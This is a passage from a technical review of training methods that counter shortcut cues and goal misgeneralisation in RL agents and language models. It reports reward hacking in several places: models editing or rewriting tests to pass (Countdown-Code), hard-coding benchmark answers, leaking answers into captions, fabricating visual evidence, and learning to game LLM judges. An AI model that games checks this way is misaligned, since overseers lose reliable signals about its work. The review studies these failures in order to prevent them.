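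The score can reasonably depend less on the description, because the image is better evidence and a description of a different photograph should not affect the score. However, this weaker dependence is a problem for anyone who treats the description as an explanation of the score.

The 7B model trained for close scores also learned to write more useful descriptions. When the untrained 7B model received them, its correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876. But the trained model depended little on the better text, since its correlation was 0.879 with the untrained model's descriptions, nearly as high as with its own. At 32B, giving the trained model the untrained model's descriptions lowered its correlation from 0.819 to 0.659. Li and colleagues also found that training made image quality easier to decode from the activations at the end of the description. Shifting those activations towards higher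 or lower quality changed the correlation by at most 0.005, no more than a shift in an unrelated direction did. This is another case where information can be decoded from a model's activations without the model relying on it.

The study also shows that the result of a with-and-without comparison depends on what replaces the evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced the description with meaningless filler or put its words in random order, no model's correlation fell by more than about 0.01. The swap shows that the untrained models relied heavily on their descriptions, but this result alone would suggest that they didn't use them at all. A model given filler can use the image instead, whereas a model given a misleading description has to follow either the description or the image. An anchor that only removes evidence can therefore give a low score to a model that relies on that evidence whenever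 it is present.

### Text cues that predict the reward

Li and colleagues also tested whether the outcome reward would teach models to exploit cues unrelated to the image. They added a short text to each request, such as a letter A or B, a statement that the photograph came from a good or bad source, a suggested rating, or a neutral sentence that appeared once or eight times. They trained one set of 7B models on examples in which the text matched the human rating about 90% of the time, and trained control models with the same texts shuffled at random. The table shows rank correlations for the first set when the cue agreed with the ratings, was reversed, or was absent.

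| Cue | Agrees with ratings | Reversed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| Good or bad source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 |
| Suggested rating | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 |
| Length of the text | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |

The control models scored between 0.814 and 0.825 in every condition. All four cues therefore improved the score when the test preserved the training correlation and made it worse than the control's when the correlation was reversed. The effect was largest for cues that carried an opinion about quality, but models also exploited the length of a meaningless text.

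The suggested ratings influenced the model even before training, when reversing them gave a correlation of −0.315. Training with shuffled suggestions removed almost all of this sensitivity, and reversed suggestions then gave a correlation of 0.817. Rewarding dependence on the written description might not have removed it, because a model could repeat the suggested rating in its description and base its score on that. The score would then depend on the description, but both would follow the wrong cue.

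## Rewarding the right intermediate decision

Making an answer depend on an earlier step helps little if that step follows the wrong cue. Developers can therefore score the step itself, such as a model's choice of tool or its description of an image, and add that score to the outcome reward. The added score matters most when good and bad steps earn the same outcome reward. For example, a model that runs a pointless web search, ignores the results and answers correctly earns the same outcome reward as one that answers correctly without searching.

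### Tags that triggered needless searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, gave a 7-billion-parameter language model a search engine and a Python interpreter. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematical ones, where running code helps. In each training run, they attached a tag to every question of one kind. The tag did not help answer the questions, but because it appeared only on that kind, it always went with the same tool.

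Three of the tags suggested searching. One named a web index as the question's source, another was the word "[REFERENCE]", and the third was an instruction to enclose the final answer in a pair of markers, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. After training with one of these tags on the factual questions, Yang and colleagues put it on mathematical questions and compared the search rate with and without it:

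ΔSearch = P(search | question, tag) − P(search | question).

The problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training questions, and from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems that the model had not trained on. The table shows the search rate in percent, first without the tag and then with it. The last two columns are for models that also trained with a penalty for unneeded tool calls.

| Tag | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with penalty | GSM8K, with penalty |
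|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | 2.7 → 22.6 | 0.9 → 40.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Answer format | 1.7 → 23.4 | 0.0 → 9.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| Reference | 1.8 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 21.3 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In models trained on the same questions without tags, adding a tag at test time raised searches by at most 1.8 points, so the association came from training with tags.

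Accuracy was an unreliable sign of unwanted searching. With the web-index tag, the model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only slightly lower than without the tag (83.0% versus 84.4%). The answer-format tag caused fewer searches on these problems but lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

### Why the code tags had little effect

Yang and colleagues also reversed the experiment by putting tags that suggested programming on the mathematical questions. After this training, adding a Python notebook header to factual questions changed the use of Python by −0.3 points, and adding a "[CODE]" tag changed it by +0.7. Adding the opening line of a Python script raised it by 5.2 points, but also by 4.1 points in a model trained without tags.

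The proposed explanation is that a shortcut forms only when the model has learned to use the tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematical questions stayed between 45% and 50%. If this is right, a model becomes more vulnerable to shortcuts as it gets better at using its tools.

Yang and colleagues also considered that the code tags might be less suggestive, so they swapped the tags. Code tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. Search tags on the mathematical questions changed needless Python use by at most 2.2 points. They conclude that competence makes the shortcut possible, and that the shortcut becomes strong when the tag's meaning fits the tool.

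The evidence about meaning is stronger than the evidence about competence, because the swap changed the tag and kept the factual task the same. The evidence about competence comes from comparing two tasks that differ in many other ways, including the tool. A more direct test would be to train the model on mathematics until it improved, then check whether the code tags began to work.

The strength of the correlation also mattered. When at least 80% of the questions with the answer-format tag were factual, the tag raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 to 21.7 points. At 70% there was no increase, and at 60% and 50% the increases were 1.4 and 2.1 points. These results suggest a threshold between 70% and 80%, but each figure comes from a single run of 30 training steps with one tag. With longer training, a weaker correlation might raise searches too.

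### A penalty for each unneeded call

To discourage these searches, Yang and colleagues added a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, as a judge. For each tool call, the judge receives the question, the name of the tool and the text that the model sent to it. It then decides whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. The total reward is

r = r_task − 0.5 · n,

where n is the number of calls that the judge finds unnecessary. Necessary calls earn no bonus, since a bonus would encourage extra ones.

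Suppose the model writes eight correct responses to a mathematical question, and two of them include a needless search. With the outcome reward alone, all eight get a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about when to search. With the penalty, the two responses that search get 0.5, which gives them an advantage of −1.73 and the other six an advantage of +0.58.

The penalty almost eliminated the needless searches, and accuracy on tagged mathematical questions improved in every case. For example, accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index tag rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

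However, it is unclear why the penalty worked so well. The training data never combined a search tag with a mathematical question, so the judge could not penalise the behaviour that the test measured. Searches on untagged mathematical questions were already rare by the end of ordinary training. The judge may therefore have applied many of the penalties to searches on factual questions that it classed as answerable from memory. If so, the model may have learned to search less in general, and the tag would then trigger few searches. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's results only for mathematical questions, so they do not rule this out.

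The experiment also gave the model little opportunity to game the judge. Training was short, and each condition had one run with one modestly sized model. Yang and colleagues did not measure the judge's accuracy or try a weaker judge. The judge reads text that the policy writes, so a policy under stronger pressure could learn to phrase its calls so that they look necessary, and larger models might be better at this.

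*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a check for this kind of deception in another setting, where a judge looks for errors in a model's statements about images. One training curve stayed stable, whereas a continuous decline would have suggested that the policy was learning to deceive the judge. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels throughout training would be a stronger check.

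### Penalising edits to the test

A penalty is easier to enforce when software can detect the unwanted step exactly, as it can in the task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to combine a list of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and a second file with a test that checks the solution. It can edit both files, and the ordinary reward is 1 whenever the test passes. The model can therefore earn the reward honestly, or by changing the target or rewriting the test to always pass.

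Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues trained a 7B model on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward, the 7B model cheated on 96.3% of problems. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty p:

- a genuine solution earns 1;
- a solution that passes by cheating earns 1 − p;
- a solution that fails the test earns 0.

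Penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the share of genuine solutions continued to grow. Instructions not to modify the test reduced cheating faster but did more harm, and the stricter of two versions reduced the share of genuine solutions to zero. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked better than any of these measures.

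The form of the penalty may explain why some cheating remained. If the model can solve a problem honestly with probability s, an honest attempt earns s on average and a successful cheat earns 1 − p. Honesty pays better only when

s > 1 − p.

With a penalty of p = 0.25, honesty earns more than cheating only if the model succeeds more than 75% of the time, and with p = 0.75 the threshold falls to 25%. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, cheating earns more than failing honestly whenever p is below 1.

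The penalty also reduced cheating on two ordinary programming benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, where the model could see at most three of the tests for each problem. It typically cheated by writing the expected answers to those tests directly into the program. Khalifa and colleagues found that as the penalty increased, the share of such cheats among programs that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

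This is encouraging because the penalty had targeted a different way of cheating. But before any of this training, the model cheated in only 3% of passing HumanEval programs, so the penalty left much of the learned behaviour in place. These figures also depend on a language model to identify cheats, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

No such judgement was necessary in the training task, because cheating always required editing the supplied problem or test, and comparing the files was enough to detect it. Many kinds of cheating leave no such trace, including the hard-coded answers on the two benchmarks, and a developer who wanted to penalise those would again depend on a fallible judge.

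### Rewarding a correct description

A model's description of an image is a different kind of intermediate step, because the answer is supposed to depend on what the description contains. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, write the usual mixed reward for this step as

J = E[R(ŷ, y) + λ · R_per(d, G)],

where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct answer, d is the description and G is a reference for judging it, such as human annotations. They treat the response as two steps. Given a question q and an image I, the model first writes the description and then the reasoning z:

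π(d, z | q, I) = π(d | q, I) · π(z | d, q).

The description reward R_per doesn't depend on the reasoning that follows, so on average it contributes nothing to the gradient of the second factor, which governs how the model gets from the description to the answer. Only the outcome reward trains that step, and it is the same for a correct guess as for a correct deduction. An auxiliary head leaves the same gap between encoding a cue and using it. The gap is wider in practice than in the formula, because the model can also reason directly from the image.

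Lu and colleagues address this by adding a full solution from a 32B model to each group of responses, so that the smaller model also learns from examples of the second step. A 7B model's average benchmark score rose from 57.2% to 58.5% with GRPO and from 56.9% to 59.5% with DAPO. These gains do not establish that the model's reasoning now relies on its descriptions.

### Testing whether the description is enough

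Another approach needs no reference description. It rewards a description if a model can answer the question from that text alone. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, trained a 3B model to write a caption, then its reasoning and then the answer. The reward is

R = r_a + r_f + 0.1 · r_c,

where r_a rewards a correct answer and r_f the required format. The caption reward r_c is 1 if the language part of the same model can answer the question from the caption.

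In one comparison, Xia and colleagues trained models on questions about charts and tested them on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions with images. The model scored 59.0% without captions, 62.6% when it had to write them, and 64.6% when it also earned the caption reward. Writing captions alone accounted for more than half of the total gain on this benchmark and three others.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use a similar test but calculate separate advantages for the description and the answer. Their 7B model averaged 52.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 50.7% for one trained on the same data with only outcome and format rewards. They also measured how often a model answered correctly after writing a description that was insufficient to reach the answer. With the description reward, the reported average of this rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4% at 3B and from 10.1%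 to 9.8% at 7B. But the rate rose on some benchmarks, and the simple mean of the seven 7B figures was 8.7% both with and without the reward.

The change could be so small because the training test checks only whether a model can answer from the description, not whether it does so when it also has the image.

### Stating more facts and using fewer

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) evaluates 788 responses to geometry and other mathematical questions whose essential information is in the image. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, listed the visual facts needed for each question. It then checked separately whether each response stated those facts correctly and whether the reasoning relied on the stated facts without changing or contradicting them.

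The table compares five 7B models. Vision-R1 had no reward for its descriptions. VPPO, the method from *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, gives more weight to tokens that depend on the image. The third column, the product of the first two, is the share of all necessary facts that a model both stated and used.

| Model | Facts stated | Stated facts used | Facts stated and used | Correct answers |
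|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.2% | 63.3% | 41.3% | 26.5% |
| Vision-R1 | 70.2% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Vision-SR1 | 74.6% | 49.4% | 36.9% | 41.8% |
| VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 45.1% |

Vision-SR1 stated more of the facts than the original model but used fewer of them, both in total and as a share of those it stated. In one example, it correctly read an angle as 55° and then used 125° for the same angle in its calculation. The description reward may not be the cause, since Vision-R1 shows much the same pattern without one.

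*Faithful-MR1* concludes that using facts matters more for accuracy than stating them. The table only partly supports this. The untrained model used a larger share of its stated facts than Vision-SR1 but gave far fewer correct answers, and VPPO raised accuracy by 15.4 points while leaving both measures almost unchanged. Also, a language model judged from the written text whether a fact was used. Changing a stated fact and checking whether the answer changed would test this more directly.

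The method named in the paper's title covers the relevant parts of the image and finds the tokens whose predictions change most. It then rewards correct responses in which the model attends more to the image at those tokens than at others. This reward raised the model's average over seven benchmarks by 2.1 points. As the table shows, the trained model used a higher share of the facts it stated but stated fewer facts, so the number it used did not rise.

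### Answers in the description

A reward for sufficient descriptions is also easy to game. Rezaei and colleagues point out in their criticism of these methods that the model can put the final answer in the description. A model that reads the description can then copy the answer, so the description earns its reward without providing any evidence.

Xia and colleagues saw something similar when they used a small, fixed penalty for drifting from the starting version. The model wrote a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. It scored 60.7% on MathVista, compared with 64.6% when the penalty started five times as high and gradually declined. When the penalty stayed at that higher level, the model eventually produced long, meaningless text. They also instructed the language model that checks captions to reply "Hacking Sample" if a caption contained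 reasoning or an answer, so that such captions received no reward.

Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, build a similar safeguard into the reward. One model alternates between two roles, an Observer that writes a caption for the question and a Solver that answers it. The Observer's reward is

r = (1 − leak) · (share of the Solver's answers that are correct),

where leak is 1 if a separate language model finds the answer in the caption and 0 otherwise.

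These filters depend on a clear line between evidence and answer, which some questions lack. If the question asks for a car's colour, an accurate caption has to contain the answer. A filter for leaked answers also doesn't stop a model from inventing evidence that leads to the right answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that earned a high reward on a chart question by answering correctly while fabricating the visual evidence.

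Even an honest caption is useful only if the Solver uses it. Miao and colleagues found that a Solver given the image too early tended to ignore the caption, which weakened the signal for improving captions. They therefore withheld the image from the Solver for the first 40 of 200 training steps. A 7B model averaged 49.6% over eight benchmarks with this delay and 47.2% without it, compared with 48.2% for a version that trained only the Solver. The delay made less difference at 3B, where removing it lowered the average from 42.5% to 41.9%.

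Once the Solver has the image again, its reward no longer requires it to use the caption. Giving it a caption of a different image, as in the experiments on rating photographs, would show whether it still relies on the caption.

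## Training examples in which the cues disagree

Most of the anchors described so far leave the training examples alone and add a term to the loss or the reward. Developers can also change the examples so that following the competing cue costs reward. In CoinRun, this means moving some of the coins. Suppose the coin lies at a random place in a share α of the training levels. A coin-seeking policy always reaches it, while a policy that runs right hits it by accident in a share q of those levels. The difference in average reward is then

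R(coin) − R(right) = 10α(1 − q).

Following the intended cue therefore earns more task reward for any positive α. A program that always headed right collected moved coins at a rate of q = 0.555. If 2% of the coins move, coin-seeking earns 0.089 points more out of 10 than always heading right.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when its position was randomized in just 2% of training levels, and that randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further.

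### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues varied where the coins could lie instead of how many levels had a moved coin. They trained agents with coins spread evenly over a range at the right end of the level, then tested them over 1,000 episodes with coins in other ranges. Training with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere. Recordings in *coinrun videos* show that this agent still dodged monsters and obstacles, so it had learned the right goal without losing those skills.

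Langosco and colleagues moved few coins but could put them anywhere in the level, while Shah and colleagues moved many coins a short distance. Shah and colleagues chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so if each position was equally likely, about two-thirds of the coins in the 20% condition were placed before the end.

Examples in which the cues disagree can also come from running training episodes long enough to reach new situations. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward for apples and loses it when monsters catch it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. Monsters were almost always present in training episodes of 25 steps, and an agent trained on these episodes kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one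 trained on episodes of 200 steps, the length used in the test.

### Maze agents that still went to the corner

Varying the goal's position worked less well in mazes. Mini and colleagues examined a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 corner region, and it often went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

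This fits poorly with the idea that training picks whichever simple rule earns the most reward. With cheese in any of 25 squares, "go to the corner" does not earn full reward, because an agent that reaches the corner may still have to find the cheese. A mixed rule of heading for the corner from far away and going for the cheese once it is close does earn full reward. The varied mazes penalised the simplest competing rule but not the mixed one. Mini and colleagues' finding that nearby cheese attracted the policy more strongly fits this account, and the pattern was mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions.

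The equivalent mixed rule in CoinRun is "run right and take the coin when it comes near". It works wherever the coin lies, because the agent starts at the far left and has to pass the coin. This may be why a small range of positions was enough there. It also means the CoinRun result does not show that the agent would turn back for a coin behind it. Starting the agent in the middle of a level, with the coin on its left, would test this.

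### Regret and rare disagreements

Developers who don't know which examples they need can let an algorithm search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies one way of doing this. Let V(π; θ) be the reward that policy π can expect in level θ, with later rewards counting slightly less. The policy's regret in that level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

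G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the levels:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ),

where Λ is the adversary's mix of levels.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99.9% of training mazes and elsewhere in 0.1%, and the policy gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. The table compares three possible policies.

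| Policy | Reward, cheese in corner | Reward, cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seeks the cheese but fails 1% of the time | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |

The corner policy's average is only 0.001 below the best, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may well settle on it. Its average is also higher than that of the policy that seeks the cheese and occasionally fails. Minimax regret reverses that order, because an adversary would give the corner policy only mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

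The paper proves a general version of each point. The first theorem assumes that rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training ends within ε of the best average reward. If the share α of distinguishing levels, where the true goal and its proxy conflict, is at most ε, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can meet this standard. The theorem shows that misgeneralisation is possible but not that it is likely, because it leaves out the network's inductive bias.

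According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment. This is because a perfect policy has no regret in any level, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy therefore has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It is also weaker if the policy cannot see the whole level, since even the best policy then has some regret.

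An adversary that selects levels for low reward, rather than high regret, can choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. Every policy scores zero on these mazes, so there is nothing to learn from them. In experiments, they made up about 80% of this adversary's collection for most training mixes, whereas 18% of ordinary corner mazes were unsolvable. The resulting agents performed badly even with the cheese in the corner. Unsolvable mazes have zero regret, so selecting for high regret tends to exclude them.

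### How many distinguishing levels were enough

The experiments used three games on a 13 × 13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, which is the competing cue. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

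They compared ordinary training on a fixed mix with two algorithms that approximate the adversary. Prioritised level replay keeps a collection of 4,096 levels for training. It estimates the current policy's regret in newly generated levels and retains those with the highest regret. ACCEL also makes small edits to the levels it trains on, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high.

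Both algorithms need a value for the best possible reward in a level. The practical estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact maximum, which is possible only in games this simple.

Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with the exact maximum was highly robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, including one level in 100,000.

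Longer ordinary training only partly substituted for the regret-based methods. In the dish game with 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The dish game also gives some evidence that the number of disagreeing examples a policy needs depends on how available the competing cue is. The observations encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to pick up. With one copy of each position, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

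### Where the search failed

In the keys game, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score by chance. The highest score so far is then below the highest possible score, which makes the estimated regret too low. As a result, the algorithm passed over the levels it needed, and multiplying levels through edits worsened the problem.

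The practical methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find. When the training mix contained none, the main version of ACCEL could not create any, because its edits never moved the cheese. A version whose edits could put the cheese anywhere succeeded even then. This is encouraging, but someone had to make the cheese's position editable. Even some of the better agents did poorly when the cheese was in certain positions.

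The method requires levels in which the competing cue fails and a reward that is correct in those levels, but developers do not need to name the cue. A correct reward is easy to provide in a maze but may be much harder in unusual situations outside a game.

### A corrective reward from a language model

If developers cannot obtain the true reward for examples in which the cues disagree, they need another source of judgement. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained a maze agent with the cheese confined to a corner region and paused training two-thirds of the way through. They then gave GPT-4 text descriptions of 300 of the agent's runs and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

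The researchers next ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs. They asked about each pair in both orders, because GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever run came second. A second network learned to predict these preferences, and its output served as a corrective reward, R_LLM. Training then resumed in the original mazes with

R′ = λR_LLM + (1 − λ)R.

In the main version λ was 1, so the corrective reward replaced the task reward R for the rest of training.

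This raised the reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere for seven of the region sizes tested, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at size 1. The corrective reward penalises runs that go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, and no such run can occur in training if the cheese never leaves the corner. Mazes in which the cues disagree shaped the reward, but the agent did not train in them. With λ = 0.5, the method was no better than the task reward alone for regions smaller than 4.

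GPT-4 correctly judged whether a run reached the cheese in 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. It solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and those all needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise a task it cannot do. But they had told GPT-4 that the goal was the cheese, and they chose the cheese's location from a longer list of possible problems that it suggested. The comparison also appears to use one agent of each kind per region size, so the differences between sizes are uncertain.

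### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm, ACE, requires much less human input. It is proprietary and described only in outline. ACE collects images, but no rewards, from the first 50 steps of 50 levels with moved coins. It compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from ordinary training to form two hypotheses about what earns reward. In CoinRun, they corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looks at a typical image for each hypothesis and picks the correct hypothesis. The agent then trains on moved-coin levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

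Over 50,000 test levels, this agent collected the coin in 71.70%, which is 12.57 percentage points more than the standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement, but they are comparing the two agents' leads over the program that always headed right (16.20 and 3.63 points). An agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses, without a human choosing between them, collected the coin in 65.42% of levels.

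Part of the gain may come from practice in the new levels. A useful control would have been an agent trained there for the same number of steps on the wrong hypothesis. The new agent also went back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind, which is better evidence that the goal changed in at least some cases.

### Disagreements in preference data

Reward models, which predict which of two responses people would prefer, can also rely on competing cues, and a policy trained on their scores inherits the problem. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid tasks to study this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If most recorded runs go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward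 stillness anywhere.

Their method has a person rank whichever run would most reduce the model's uncertainty about its parameters. It then places that run in an ordered list, so each answer implies many further comparisons. In one task with the water cue, the average return rose from 8.70 to 17.65, mainly because fewer training runs learned the wrong goal. With five training runs per task, Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence not particularly strong, and every method failed on one of the six tasks. Like prioritised level replay, the approach can find informative disagreements only if the data contain some.

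For language models, developers can produce disagreements by editing text. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, take each preferred response and use fixed rules to neutralise features such as formatting, length and tone while keeping the content. If the model's score for the preferred response exceeds its score for the rejected one by m, and by m′ after the edit, the change is

Δ = |m − m′|.

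The example's sensitivity s is the average Δ over its edited versions, plus a penalty for each edit that makes the model prefer the rejected response. Its weight in training is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If removing bullet points reduces the lead from 0.8 to 0.3, for instance, the example keeps half its weight. If the lead becomes −0.4, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. The edited responses serve only to identify pairs that the model currently ranks by surface features, so that those pairs have less influence on training. They are never used as training examples.

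On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Results on easy examples hardly changed. Guessing between two responses would score 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled by surface features to performing at chance, which is still far from reliably judging content.

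The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy was 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. When they updated the weights continually, it reached 73.1%. The poor result with fixed weights also makes it unlikely that arbitrary reweighting would have helped. However, the rules cover only surface features that someone thought to neutralise, and the method does not test the rejected responses for the same features.

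### Compared with added losses

A loss on a network's attribution map or activations can fall without changing the policy's behaviour. Examples in which the cues disagree avoid this problem for the cue they vary, because the policy loses reward whenever it acts on the wrong one. They also add no separate score that the policy could exploit. However, they don't help with cues that never vary. If a maze generator always draws the cheese in yellow, training gives the policy no incentive to rely on the cheese's shape rather than its colour, even if an adversary chooses among the mazes. Shah and colleagues note that developers often fail to anticipate the relevant variation even in image classification, and that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. Making one cue unreliable can also increase reliance on another. For example, training a language model on harmless requests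 with alarming words made it depend more on formatting.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had both an auxiliary loss and a competing cue that never failed in training. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and a partner that knew the order often accompanied it. The auxiliary loss trained the agent to predict the partner's position, but nothing rewarded it for following. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. It is unknown whether the auxiliary loss contributed, because Shah and colleagues did not compare the agent with one trained without that loss. They cite the agent's developers, who suggest training with a wider range of partners so that following sometimes fails.

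## What happens when the anchor and the reward compete

When two cues earn the same task reward, even a lightly weighted anchor can lead the policy to rely on the intended one. But relying on the intended cue often earns less task reward, for instance because the coin is hard to spot or the photograph is blurred, while the competing cue is easy to see and almost always right. The anchor then has to make up for the lost reward, and the policy may learn to earn the anchor's reward while still relying on the competing cue.

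### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A correct answer receives a reward of 1. The competing cue leads to the correct answer with probability 1 − ε, and the intended cue with probability 1 − c. The anchor adds λ to the reward of any policy that appears to rely on the intended cue. A policy that games the anchor also receives λ but loses k, perhaps because gaming takes extra text or causes a few mistakes. The table gives the expected rewards for ε = 0.02, c = 0.05 and λ = 0.1.

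| Policy | Expected payoff | If k = 0.10 | If k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the anchor | 1 − ε | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Relies on the intended cue | 1 − c + λ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Games the anchor | 1 − ε − k + λ | 0.98 | 1.07 |

Real reliance earns the most when gaming is expensive, and gaming earns the most when it is cheap.

Real reliance beats ignoring the anchor only if 1 − c + λ > 1 − ε, which simplifies to

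λ > c − ε.

Here any weight above 0.03 is enough. Real reliance beats gaming only if 1 − c + λ > 1 − ε − k + λ, which simplifies to

c < ε + k.

Both policies receive the same λ-weighted term, so λ cancels. With k = 0.01, the condition fails because 0.05 is more than 0.03, and it would still fail if λ were 10. A large weight can also do harm. Wang and colleagues saw PAPO models collapse when the reward for depending on the image was too large.

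Developers therefore have to change the other quantities. They can raise ε by adding training examples in which the cues disagree. If the competing cue failed in 6% of examples, relying on the intended cue would earn the most reward even without an anchor. They can also lower c by making the inputs clearer. A small penalty can be enough when the intended behaviour loses no task reward, as can happen when a policy skips the needless web searches that Yang and colleagues studied.

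Developers can also try to detect gaming. If a filter catches a share d of it and withholds the payment, gaming earns 1 − ε − k + (1 − d)λ, and real reliance wins when

dλ > c − ε − k.

Now the weight matters again. With k = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and a filter that catches 30% of gaming, gaming earns 1.04 and real reliance still earns 1.05. But the detection rate may fall during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how policies trained against an evaluator can learn to exploit its weaknesses, even when the evaluator is a signal meant for oversight.

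### Gradient starvation

These payoffs are for finished policies, but training also has to get from one policy to another. If one cue works early in training, the network stops making most of the errors from which it could have learned a second cue. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

A classifier is the easiest place to see how a competing cue slows learning of the intended one. With the standard loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At the start of training with two labels, p is about 0.5. Once the competing cue has raised p to 0.98, 1 − p has dropped from 0.5 to 0.02, so the network learns about the intended cue from the same example 25 times more slowly.

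*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

which means that making the first feature stronger leaves the network responding less to the second. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two are slightly coupled. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters. In a small experiment with an ordinary network, neither longer training nor several standard regularisers made the network use the neglected feature.

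The paper's remedy is a penalty on the size of the network's outputs:

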